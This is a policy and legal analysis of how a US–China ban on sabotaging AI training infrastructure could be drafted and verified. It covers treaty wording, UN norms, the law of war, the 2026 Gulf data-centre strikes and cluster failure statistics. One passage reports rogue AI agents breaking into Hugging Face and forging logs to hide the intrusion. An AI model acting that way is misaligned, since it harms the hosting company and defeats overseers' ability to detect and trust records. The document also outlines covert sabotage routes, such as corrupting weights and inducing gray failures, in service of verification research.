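# Verifying bans on sabotage of AI training infrastructure between rival states

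## Why rival states might attack each other's AI training

Developers produce the most capable AI systems through training runs, in which a large cluster of chips computes for weeks or months. Companies in the United States and China carry out most of the largest runs, and both governments treat the results as a matter of national power, which makes the clusters possible targets. Under a sabotage ban, states would promise not to sabotage each other's training infrastructure or models, even in retaliation for an earlier attack. The United States and China have not publicly made such a promise, though in 2026 they began to talk about the risks of AI more generally.

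### What a training run needs

A model starts as a very long list of more or less random numbers, called weights. In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, calculate how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions slightly, exchange their results over a fast internal network and apply the changes. They repeat this step many thousands of times. Each chip usually waits for the others before starting the next step, so one faulty chip or cable can hold up the whole cluster. Engineers therefore periodically save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can restart from the latest one instead of from the beginning.

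AI training depends on ordinary industrial equipment as well as chips. The largest clusters draw hundreds of megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat, and pumps and chillers must remove that heat continuously or the chips slow down and switch off. The electricity arrives through substations and lines that the AI company often does not own, and a large transformer can take a year or more to replace. An attacker can therefore stop a training run by disabling the power or cooling, without touching the chips. Training infrastructure in the full sense means the chips, networks, software, power and cooling together.

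Training an AI model produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, and although the file took months of computing to make, copying it costs almost nothing. This is why theft, corruption and demolition do such different damage. A spy who copies the weights leaves the owner with a working model but no longer the only copy, and the owner may never discover the theft. An intruder who tampers with the training data, the software or the weights can leave the owner with a model that performs worse than it should or misbehaves only in rare circumstances, and every later checkpoint may inherit the damage. A missile strike is obvious within seconds. It destroys the owner's chips and forces a long rebuilding, and the 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf showed that this danger is real, but the model survives if a recent checkpoint is stored in another city.

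Sabotage means deliberately damaging, delaying or corrupting a rival's AI project by cyber or physical means. A sabotage ban would not cover copying, which is espionage. The distinction is less clear in practice, because an intruder with enough access to read a file can often change it too.

### Fear and retaliation

One motive for attacking a rival's AI training is fear of what the resulting model might make possible. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two sizes of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals in most contests, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks a country's critical infrastructure all at once, but nuclear deterrence would still hold. With a "strategic monopoly", it would escape nuclear deterrence as well, perhaps because its AI could locate every hidden submarine and mobile launcher, or stop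 missiles in flight. A government that expects a rival to gain a strategic monopoly has a reason to act early, because afterwards it may be unable to act at all. The paper adds that even a well-intentioned rival would endanger everyone else if it lost control of its own AI. It proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage deters any state's bid for AI dominance.

"Superintelligence Strategy" offers historical evidence that is weaker than its logic. It cites Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, who proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States, which seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The cases show that fear of a rival's breakthrough can lead to serious consideration of a preventive strike, but also that governments can decide against one. The premise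 that AI will confer a comparable monopoly is a forecast.

Still, leaders talk as though they believe something like it. After meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in November 2026, President Donald Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's name for AI, short for "super intelligence" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous For Major Military Actions’*). Washington also already tries to slow Chinese training by lawful means. On 16 November it announced restrictions meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, and Beijing threatened countermeasures (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). These export controls are strong evidence that each side cares how fast the other trains, though a government that can hold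 a rival back lawfully has less need for sabotage.

The other motive is retaliation, which does not depend on any theory of superintelligence. A government that believes a rival has ruined one of its training runs may strike back to cancel the lead the rival gained, or to discourage a second attempt. That belief may be a false alarm, in which the government mistakes an ordinary fault or another party's act for sabotage by the rival. AI adds a new source of such mistakes. A Chinese expert, summarised in the newsletter aisafetychina, warns that people could misread malfunctioning AI systems as deliberate attacks.

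A state might mistake an intrusion by rogue AI agents for an attack ordered by its rival. In July 2026, nearly 700 rogue agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide the intrusion, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese laboratory during a training run, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion by American software and falsified logs, and would have had no quick way to learn whether anyone in Washington had ordered it.

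### Checking a promise or punishing a breach

A government in that position would need verification, attribution and reciprocal deterrence. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its promise. Under a sabotage ban, inspectors might examine a failed cooling system and its records to decide whether a pump wore out or an intruder switched it off. Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack and which state, if any, is responsible. An investigator might trace the intruder's code to a group of hackers and then show that a government directed them. Reciprocal deterrence means that each side holds back because the other can punish an attack and has said it would. For example, a state might leave its rival's clusters alone because the rival could disable that state's clusters in return and has announced that it would.

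If a neutral third party cannot verify a sabotage ban, the ban must rest on the threat of retaliation. A neutral third party is a body that neither rival controls and that both allow to investigate or judge. Both verification and deterrence depend on good evidence. A state that cannot tell sabotage from an accident such as a burst pipe, or one attacker from another, does not know when to retaliate or against whom. Better evidence would therefore help both a government that trusts only its own power to punish and one that hopes for an impartial judge.

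### Where US–China diplomacy stands

The American and Chinese governments are not yet negotiating over any of this. When Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote about their AI contacts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (September 2026), the most recent official dialogue she could point to was from May 2024, before Trump returned to office. She found the gap remarkable. Since May 2026, the two countries' leaders have held a series of meetings with a little more on AI each time, though the American and Chinese accounts do not quite match.

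Trump and Xi met in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, and the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) counted few major new deals. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May covers Iran, aircraft, beef and rare earths, but does not mention AI. Two days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Standard noted that Guo was confirming what the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had already told the press, so the omission from the fact sheet is not an American denial. According to The Wire China, American media had listed unexpected behaviour of AI systems, autonomous weapons and the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors as the topics for the summit. Neither government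 confirmed the list.

**Washington, September.** By late summer, cyberattacks directed by AI were on the agenda. Nikkei reported that the Americans wanted above all to discuss how to curb them, and Reuters reported that they would ask laboratories on both sides to "police themselves" and share information that could stop such attacks from spreading. The Next Web, which relayed both reports, cautioned that they rested on anonymous sources. These proposals concern attacks carried out with AI, so they overlap with a ban on sabotaging AI training only where one country's AI agents break into another's training cluster.

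On 20 September, Bessent proposed a narrower system to Chinese officials in Manhattan, under which the two countries would notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security (Associated Press, *Bessent*, 2026). He left chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing did not respond immediately (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Within a week, the leaders had agreed to something similar.

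The United States and China put their agreement on AI cooperation in writing, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. In the American version, the countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese version is nearly identical, but uses "AI" throughout and puts the exchange in November. The White House claimed that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term; the Chinese foreign ministry stated only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The disagreement over terms is harmless, but neither quoted passage defines an incident, which matters for a sabotage ban. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid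 AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

The gap remained more than six weeks later. Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and let the two sides compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also described a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but VOA, the American broadcaster, reported that he did not say whether it was working.

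Accounts differ most over the 19 November meeting in Shenzhen. On the American side, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of their content or timing.

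The Chinese account is broader and vaguer. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that the technology always remains under human control, Global Times (2026) reported, citing the official news agency. He may have meant this to include military decisions, but the Chinese foreign ministry named no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same report recalls a narrower understanding from November 2024, when Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement that Bessent described is so far one party's oral report of a shared view, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* says that no written statement from Shenzhen contained it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge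 of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

China and the United States are also holding military talks, which are moving slowly. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Chinese readout in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Defence officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November. On 3 December, days before a fourth Trump–Xi meeting was due, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported that a memorandum on preventing accidents remained unfinished, partly because of disagreement within the American administration.

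Neither government mentions attacks on AI infrastructure in these published passages and reported remarks from May to early December, let alone promises to refrain from them. There is also no sign of a neutral third party. Trump has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported, and shortly before the September summit Washington asked the G20 to write no AI rules, a position that China joined. Both governments accept bilateral talks, but an outside investigator would be a much larger request. The incident channel is the closest thing they have to a tool for a sabotage ban. If a training run failed suspiciously, one government could use the channel to ask the other whether it was responsible, provided that both counted the failure as an incident, but nothing agreed so far would give the government that asked a way to check the suspect's answer.

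## What a ban would forbid and what the law already forbids

Suppose a substation burns down and a training cluster loses power for a month. Whether anyone has broken a sabotage ban depends first on the ban's wording. If it protects only the cluster, an investigator has no case, because the ban doesn't cover the substation. If it also protects the power supply, the investigator has to find out whether someone started the fire on purpose. If it forbids hidden access to control systems, the investigator may have to search the power company's computers even when nothing has been damaged. The drafters therefore decide how much a neutral third party would later have to prove. They must settle which objects the ban protects, which acts it forbids, whether a victim may retaliate with sabotage, and whether the ban holds in war.

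### Objects and acts

A ban that protected only training clusters would be hard to apply, because the same chips can train a model one week and run it for customers (inference) the next. Outsiders can seldom tell which is happening. Cloud companies do not publish who their clients are or where they host each client's work, and they can move that work between regions, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defence think tank. An attacker could therefore claim that the building it hit was only doing inference at the time. The drafters could remove this excuse by protecting every site above a certain size, say 100 megawatts, whatever its use. An investigator could confirm the size from the electricity supply, but the ban would then also protect computing for banks and armed forces.

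A ban that left out power and cooling would be easy to evade, because an attacker can stop a training run without touching the chips. Power stations are harder to include, because one that supplies a cluster usually supplies a city too. If the ban covered every station that supplies a cluster, each side would be promising to spare much of the other's grid, and investigators might have to explain blackouts that had nothing to do with AI. A more workable ban would limit its coverage of power and cooling to equipment that serves only the cluster, such as its own substation, generators and chillers.

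An attack on a chip factory could delay the next generation of clusters, though it would not interrupt a training run. The most advanced factories are in Taiwan, so a US–China ban that covered them would raise the dispute over the island's status. Stored weights present a different problem, because the owner may keep copies in several cities and has good reason to hide where they are. A ban could protect the weights wherever they are stored, but the victim would have to show an investigator what the file contained before the intrusion.

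Physical damage is the easiest of these acts to verify, because something has visibly stopped working. Corruption may leave everything running, so an investigator must first prove that the model is worse than it should be. A sabotage ban sensibly leaves out theft, because states routinely spy on each other, international law does not forbid espionage as such, and a promise not to copy weights would be difficult to believe and even more difficult to verify.

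Hidden access to a laboratory's network, planted for later use, is hard to classify because it serves a spy and a saboteur equally well. Forbidding it would let the victim complain as soon as it finds the access, before any damage, but would also make much ordinary espionage a breach. If the ban allows it, both sides may prepare the attack they have promised not to make. A compromise would be to forbid hidden access only in the systems that control power and cooling. Those systems hold few secrets worth stealing, so an intruder there could not easily claim to be only spying.

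### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

Governments have already accepted wording close to a ban on sabotage by cyberattack. A UN expert group recommended that no state should conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its operation (United Nations, 2015). UN members reaffirmed this norm and ten others in *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (United Nations, 2025) and described them as "voluntary, non-binding". A state that ignores the norm may lose some standing but does not break a treaty by doing so.

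The norm has several gaps. It applies only to cyber activity, so it does not cover a drone strike on the same building. It is also limited to activity that is already "contrary to [a state's] obligations under international law", and according to the Cyber Policy Portal, a UN research institute's database, UN members have since confirmed that the norms do not limit action that international law otherwise permits. The norm therefore adds detail to existing obligations without creating a new one. Finally, the text refers to infrastructure that provides "services to the public". A cloud site that runs a bank's payments plainly fits that description, but a cluster in the middle of a training run does not yet serve anyone. The cluster's owner could reply that damaging critical infrastructure breaches the norm even if the public loses no service, and the wording allows either reading.

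Each state decides which infrastructure on its territory is critical, according to guidance that a later expert group gave the United Nations in 2021. The group gave examples including energy, water, transport and telecommunications, and added that states may designate more. The United States and China could therefore each bring their own training clusters under the norm without anyone else's agreement. RUSI notes that American, British and EU rules already treat data centres as critical or essential, and in 2025 UN members named data centres and cloud services among the systems increasingly vulnerable to cyberattack. But if each side writes its own list and need not publish it, a rival can claim it did not know a site was listed. One proposal in the Cyber Policy Portal would have had states agree on a common definition before considering a prohibition, which is the better order for any rule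 that an outsider is supposed to check.

The words "intentionally" and "knowingly support" matter as much as the list. If the rogue agents that broke into Hugging Face had instead wrecked a Chinese training run, the United States would have violated this norm only if it had knowingly supported them. A separate norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber acts, would still have applied. Under the 2021 guidance, the victim should notify the state from which the activity comes, and that state should acknowledge the notice and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. This goes further than the published terms of the US–China incident channel, but the suspected state still controls the evidence on its territory, and the guidance appoints nobody to judge the result.

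According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, UN members have repeatedly recognised that they could develop further norms, so a clause on AI training would fit an existing process. The drafters would find it harder to decide what a victim may do once it believes a rival has broken the rule.

### Answering sabotage with sabotage

International law gives the victim state a limited right to take countermeasures. These are acts that would normally breach an obligation, such as disrupting a foreign network, but that a state may commit to make a wrongdoer comply with its own obligations. The International Law Commission, a body of experts elected by the UN General Assembly to codify international law, set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely rely on them. Under the UN's 2021 guidance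 on cyber incidents, a victim's response should also respect the law on wrongful acts.

Under the articles, a state may take countermeasures only against the state responsible for the wrong, and only to get it to stop or make reparation, not to punish it. The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. The victim must first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once if its rights are in urgent danger. It may not use force, and it must end the measures when the other state complies. The Commission's commentary adds that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk and commits a wrong itself if it was mistaken about having been wronged.

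Sabotaging the rival's training in return would rarely pass these tests. China might, for example, secretly corrupt an American model because it believes American hackers ruined a Chinese training run. The secrecy would defeat the purpose of a countermeasure, because the United States cannot comply with a demand it has not received. Corrupted weights are also hard to restore unless the victim knows which copy is clean. Openly demanding compensation and then cutting off a cluster's network for two days would come much closer to a lawful countermeasure. But if the Chinese run failed because of a bad cable, either response would be an unprovoked attack.

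States are free to agree on stricter rules than those in the articles, so a ban could include a promise not to retaliate in kind. That promise would also make verification much easier, because the investigator could examine each attack on its own. If retaliation in kind were lawful, the accused state could reply that it was answering an earlier attack, and the investigator would have to judge that attack too, and perhaps the one before it. The ban would also have to state that it stays in force after a breach. Otherwise, the ordinary law of treaties would let the injured party suspend or end a two-party treaty after a serious breach and then retaliate legally. The victim could still impose tariffs and sanctions or claim compensation, but a government that has just lost a year's lead may consider these remedies too weak.

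### When a war begins

In 2015, as the UN experts were finishing their work, Just Security, an American journal of law and national security, reported that the United States had proposed several of the cyber norms as rules for peacetime. The UN Charter already prohibits a peacetime missile strike, because it bans the use of force outside self-defence and action by the Security Council, although some writers dispute how that applies to a dangerous AI project. A peacetime sabotage ban would therefore add most on cyberattacks that fall short of force.

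An attacker can end a ban that applies only in peacetime by starting an armed conflict. Legally, an armed conflict begins when one state engages in hostilities against another, whether or not anyone declares war. The first missile strike on a cluster would violate the ban but might also end it, leaving only the law of war to protect the cluster from further strikes.

The main text on targets in that law is Additional Protocol I of 1977, a supplement to the Geneva Conventions. It allows attacks only on military objectives. To qualify, an object must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it must offer "a definite military advantage" at the time. All other objects are civilian, and the protocol protects them from both attacks and reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts of war meant to force the other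 side to stop breaking the law. A state bound by the protocol therefore may not bomb a civilian data centre in retaliation for the bombing of its own.

China has joined the protocol but the United States has not, so the treaty would not bind either of them in a war between the two. This makes little practical difference to what counts as a military objective, because the US military accepts the protocol's definition. It matters more for reprisals. The United States has long objected to the protocol's ban on reprisals against civilians and their property, and does not regard the ban as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. In a US–China war, a written promise not to retaliate against data centres would therefore add a protection that existing law does not clearly provide.

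### The strikes of March 2026

The first known air attacks on commercial data centres came on 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran. Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and a drone that came down near a third in Bahrain damaged it. AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and fire, and identified them as drones on 2 March, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. Fortune (2026) reported that the company listed structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

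AWS divides each cloud region into "availability zones", groups of data centres far enough apart that one disaster should not stop them all. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Customers who reported outages included three banks in the Emirates and the ride-hailing company Careem (Abuwasel, 2026, *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes*). A second zone in Bahrain failed in April and took the whole region offline. According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026), AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the Emirati zones. Most customers in Bahrain had moved out before April on AWS's advice, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

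*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to the news agency Fars, Iran deliberately targeted the Bahrain site to "identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. This is an odd reason, because a drone strike is a poor way to find out what a server is doing. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites, and suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors, disrupt daily life and warn everyone who supports the American military. Fars's claim also does not settle whether Iran aimed at the Bahrain site, because a drone that lands beside a building may have missed it or been aimed at something else.

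Iran later gave reasons that had more to do with retaliation. On 2 April, its Revolutionary Guards claimed strikes on Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain as a response to the killing of Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Dubai denied the Oracle strike, while Bahrain confirmed a hit on Batelco, a local partner of Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*. In July, the Guards claimed another attack on Amazon's main site in Bahrain, in response to an American strike on an unfinished nuclear plant at Darkhovin (Euronews, 2026). Nobody could independently verify this claim, according to Aaj News' *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026), and the AWS status page showed no sign of an attack a day later, according to w.media's *Iran targets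 Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). Investigators would therefore have to check claims of responsibility as carefully as denials.

Iran hit, or claimed to hit, data centres in response to killings and an attack on a nuclear plant, not to attacks of the same kind. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE* reports that Iran also threatened to destroy energy and computing infrastructure across the region if the United States attacked Iranian power plants. The threat came in a video that showed the desert site of Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI campus. A ban that forbade only sabotage in response to sabotage would not have covered any of these cases. To cover them, it would have to protect data centres regardless of what the other side had done beforehand.

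The evidence for attacks on data centres in Tehran is thinner. Moffet and Travers write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two on 5 March, in response to the strikes in the Gulf. SMEX, a digital-rights organisation, attributes its similar account to "civil society reports" and adds that one of the sites reportedly had links to the Revolutionary Guards. On 11 March a missile destroyed a Bank Sepah building in Tehran. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) called it a "digital security center" that was processing soldiers' pay. According to IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026), an Iranian military spokesperson called it a bank branch. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the branch had been full of employees (The Jerusalem Post). The building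 may have been both a branch and a digital security center.

A strike on 6 April came closest to AI. According to state media cited in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026), it damaged a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran that supports Iran's AI platform and other digital services. Israel had announced that it would attack what it alleged was military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. Supporting the platform may mean running models rather than training them, so it is unclear whether even this strike hit training infrastructure.

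### The dispute over dual use

Whether Iran's strikes on AWS were lawful depends on whether any armed force was using the data centers, which nobody has made public. The American military uses AWS, and American media reported that it used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, during the attacks on Iran. But Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* points out that a military contract with Amazon is not enough to make a data center a lawful target, because the legal test applies to each building. American rules generally keep military data in the United States or on military premises, so these sites are unlikely to have stored it. A more plausible use would be running AI close to the battlefield to reduce delays. The analysis concludes that the strikes were unlawful if armed forces were not using the buildings and almost certainly would not have used them later.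 An attacker in doubt must presume that a building is civilian and may not attack it.

If the sites did serve an armed force, they would be "dual-use" objects, meaning that they do both military and civilian work, and lawyers disagree about how to judge an attack on them. The law of war forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. Just Security ascribes to the United States and Israel the view that the whole building becomes a military objective and the attacker need not count the loss of the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must count that loss, which could make the same strike unlawful. Lawyers also disagree about whether lost data counts as harm.

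Moffet and Travers take a stricter view. They call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes and argue that an attack on a mixed data centre risks being indiscriminate even when armed forces use it, since a bomb cannot hit only the military servers. Desmarais's *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* reports that Vincent Boulanin of the peace research institute SIPRI also thought the sites were very likely civilian and the strikes unlawful. Abuwasel, by contrast, argues that private technology inevitably becomes a legitimate target once armed forces use part of it. He cites a 1923 arbitration in which a British telegraph company unsuccessfully sought compensation for cables that the US Navy had cut during the Spanish-American War. The award supports his view that Amazon is unlikely to win compensation, but it is weaker evidence about which targets are lawful now, since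 it came half a century before the protocol.

Training clusters have weaker legal protection than the AWS sites. Just Security argues that a data centre can be a military objective if it is training AI for military use or will do so, but not if it only did so in the past. A frontier model is usually a general-purpose product that an army may adopt later. The US Defense Department's manual requires a military advantage that is more than speculative but allows it to lie in the future, so a government has plenty of room to argue that a rival's largest training run is a military objective. The training runs that rivals fear most are therefore among those that existing law protects least reliably in war.

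### A narrow clause and a broad one

Suppose that Iran, the United States, Israel, the UAE and Bahrain had all signed a sabotage ban before March 2026. A narrow version might read:

> In peacetime, no party shall deliberately destroy or disable a training cluster on the agreed list, or the power and cooling equipment on its site, even in response to an earlier attack.

An investigator could apply most of this clause quickly. The list, which could work like the one for nuclear installations that India and Pakistan exchange, shows whether the clause protects a site, and damage to a listed site is usually visible. But the clause would have prohibited almost none of the attacks in this war. AWS's sites in the Gulf were ordinary cloud data centres, and no public evidence shows that anyone trained large models there. The Bank Sepah building would not have qualified either. The data centre at Sharif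 University might have been on the list, but Iran and its attackers had been at war for five weeks by then, so the clause would no longer have applied. If AWS had been running a listed cluster in the UAE, the first drone strikes on 1 March might have counted as a breach, because Iran's bombardment began the armed conflict between Iran and the UAE. Lawyers could still argue over whether a missile that landed in Dubai the day before had already started that conflict.

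A broad version might read:

> At all times, including in war, and whatever another party has done, no party shall damage, corrupt or impair any data centre, chip factory or stored model weights, or the power, cooling and networks that serve them, or plant hidden access for doing so.

This clause would clearly have covered the strikes in the UAE. AWS confirmed the damage, the Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility, and military software at the sites would have been no defence, so the dispute over dual use would not have mattered. The damage in Bahrain would also have been a breach, even if the drone was meant for something else, because the clause does not require intent. In Tehran, an investigator would have had to enter the ruins of the Bank Sepah building to learn whether it held a data centre and to identify whose missile destroyed it. The threatened American attacks on Iranian power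 plants would have been breaches if the plants fed any data centre, as most plants on a national grid do.

The broad clause is thus easier to apply to Iran's strikes than existing law is, but much harder for a government at war to accept, because it would have to spare a building from which its enemy was choosing targets. James Shires of the think tank Virtual Routes told Desmarais that an agreement against attacking data centres was unlikely if opponents were openly willing to strike critical infrastructure. The drafters could exempt sites that do military work, but then the investigator would again need client records that cloud companies do not disclose. Moffet and Travers, like SMEX, want armed forces and civilians to use separate data centres, which would let an inspector establish before a war whether a site does military work. But armed forces rent commercial clouds partly for their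 advanced chips, and the Israeli military has argued that it could not get the same capability from state-owned data centres.

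## Telling sabotage from ordinary failure in a training run

Under either clause, someone has to notice an attack before anyone can investigate it. A physical strike is obvious, but if a training run goes slightly worse than planned, its owner may blame bad luck, perhaps correctly.

Hendrycks and colleagues rank attacks on AI projects by how visible they are. Covert sabotage ranks just above spying, and involves insiders or hackers tampering with the training data or the weights, or making chips fail more often. Cyberattacks that openly stop the cooling or the power rank higher, and physical strikes rank higher still. Covert methods appeal to an attacker partly because the result of a training run is hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, "providing cover to many cyberattacks". The more often training goes wrong by itself, the better that cover is. The victim of a covert attack sees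 only that the run stops, slows down or produces a worse model, all of which happen regularly without any attacker.

### How often training clusters fail

The best-known failure figures come from Meta's training of Llama 3 in 2024. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *From Detection to Recovery* also records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. That is about one failure for every 1,600 days of work by a single GPU, compared with one for every 2,100 at Meta. The two clusters were thus about equally reliable per chip, and the larger one failed more often mainly because it had more parts.

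More recent figures come from Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*. The team, most of it at Meta, classified 678 interruptions of a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | 155 | 22.9% |
| Devices on the server's internal connections | 122 | 18.0% |
| Timeouts in communication between GPUs | 61 | 9.0% |
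| Faulty GPU calculation | 50 | 7.4% |
| Software bugs | 48 | 7.1% |
| Invalid or silently wrong numbers | 37 | 5.5% |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 5.3% |
| Unknown | 7 | 1.0% |
| Server cooling | 2 | 0.3% |
| All others | 160 | 23.6% |

A saboteur who broke the cooling would therefore stand out, while one who made a few memory chips fail would be hard to distinguish from 155 similar cases. The small number of failures with unknown causes offers limited reassurance, because most of the recorded causes name the part that failed, not why it failed. When engineers deliberately caused about 1,500 failures that made jobs hang, Meta's tool for locating faults identified the right server 97.8% of the time, but an investigator would still have to find out why that server failed.

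An unusual rise in one kind of failure is also weak evidence of an attack. Faulty GPU calculation used to be the most common cause of failure in Meta's job but is now the fourth most common, while device failures have risen from a negligible share to 18%. New equipment also changes the pattern. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which one generation of GPUs had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the previous generation. An inspector who judged a new cluster by an old one's failure rate could easily mistake ordinary failures for sabotage.

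*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives failure figures for a whole computing platform at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Over three months and 778,135 training jobs, there were 38,236 "explicit" failures, in which an error message or similar signal helps to locate the fault, and 5,948 "implicit" ones, in which the job hangs, slows down or goes wrong without a clear signal. The same symptom often had different causes. In one month of large jobs, 62 crashed because a program tried to use memory it should not have touched. The company's own code caused 41 of these crashes and the infrastructure caused 21.

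ByteDance's engineers often do not need to know the cause of a failure. Idle GPUs are expensive, so when a fault is hard to locate, they remove a whole group of machines, typically eight when only one or two are faulty, and restart the job on spares. Some faults leave nothing broken. "Leto" reports that across 19 large ByteDance jobs, 22.7% of failures went away when engineers restarted training on the same hardware. Restarting makes sense for a company, but an investigator may arrive to find the suspect machine restarted and working perfectly. A sabotage ban would need a rule about which machines and records the owner must set aside after a suspicious failure.

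A machine that slows down is harder to notice than one that stops. Engineers call it a "gray failure" when a part keeps working below its normal speed, and *MCCL* (2026) warns that the problem can persist over thousands of training steps. Because most chips wait for the slowest, a saboteur who wanted only to delay a rival could cause a gray failure deliberately. ByteDance once traced such a slowdown to a diagnostic tool that had unexpectedly changed the speed settings of some GPUs. An outside investigator who found those changes might well have suspected an intruder.

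### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip calculates a wrong number and reports no error. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) lists worn parts, manufacturing defects and, more rarely on Earth, radiation among the causes. Heat and heavy use make corruption more likely. Memory chips carry extra bits that help detect and repair damaged data, but those bits do not help when the processor miscalculates. The chips combine their results at every step, so one machine's mistake can reach every copy of the model.

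Meta blamed silent corruption for six of the Llama 3 interruptions, and Google estimated that it occurred once every week or two during training of its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In the newer Meta job, engineers traced all 37 interruptions from bad numbers to seven servers, and each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Error records may not help. When Meta investigated silent corruption in ordinary processors, none of the affected machines had logs or health data that showed the fault (*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, 2021).

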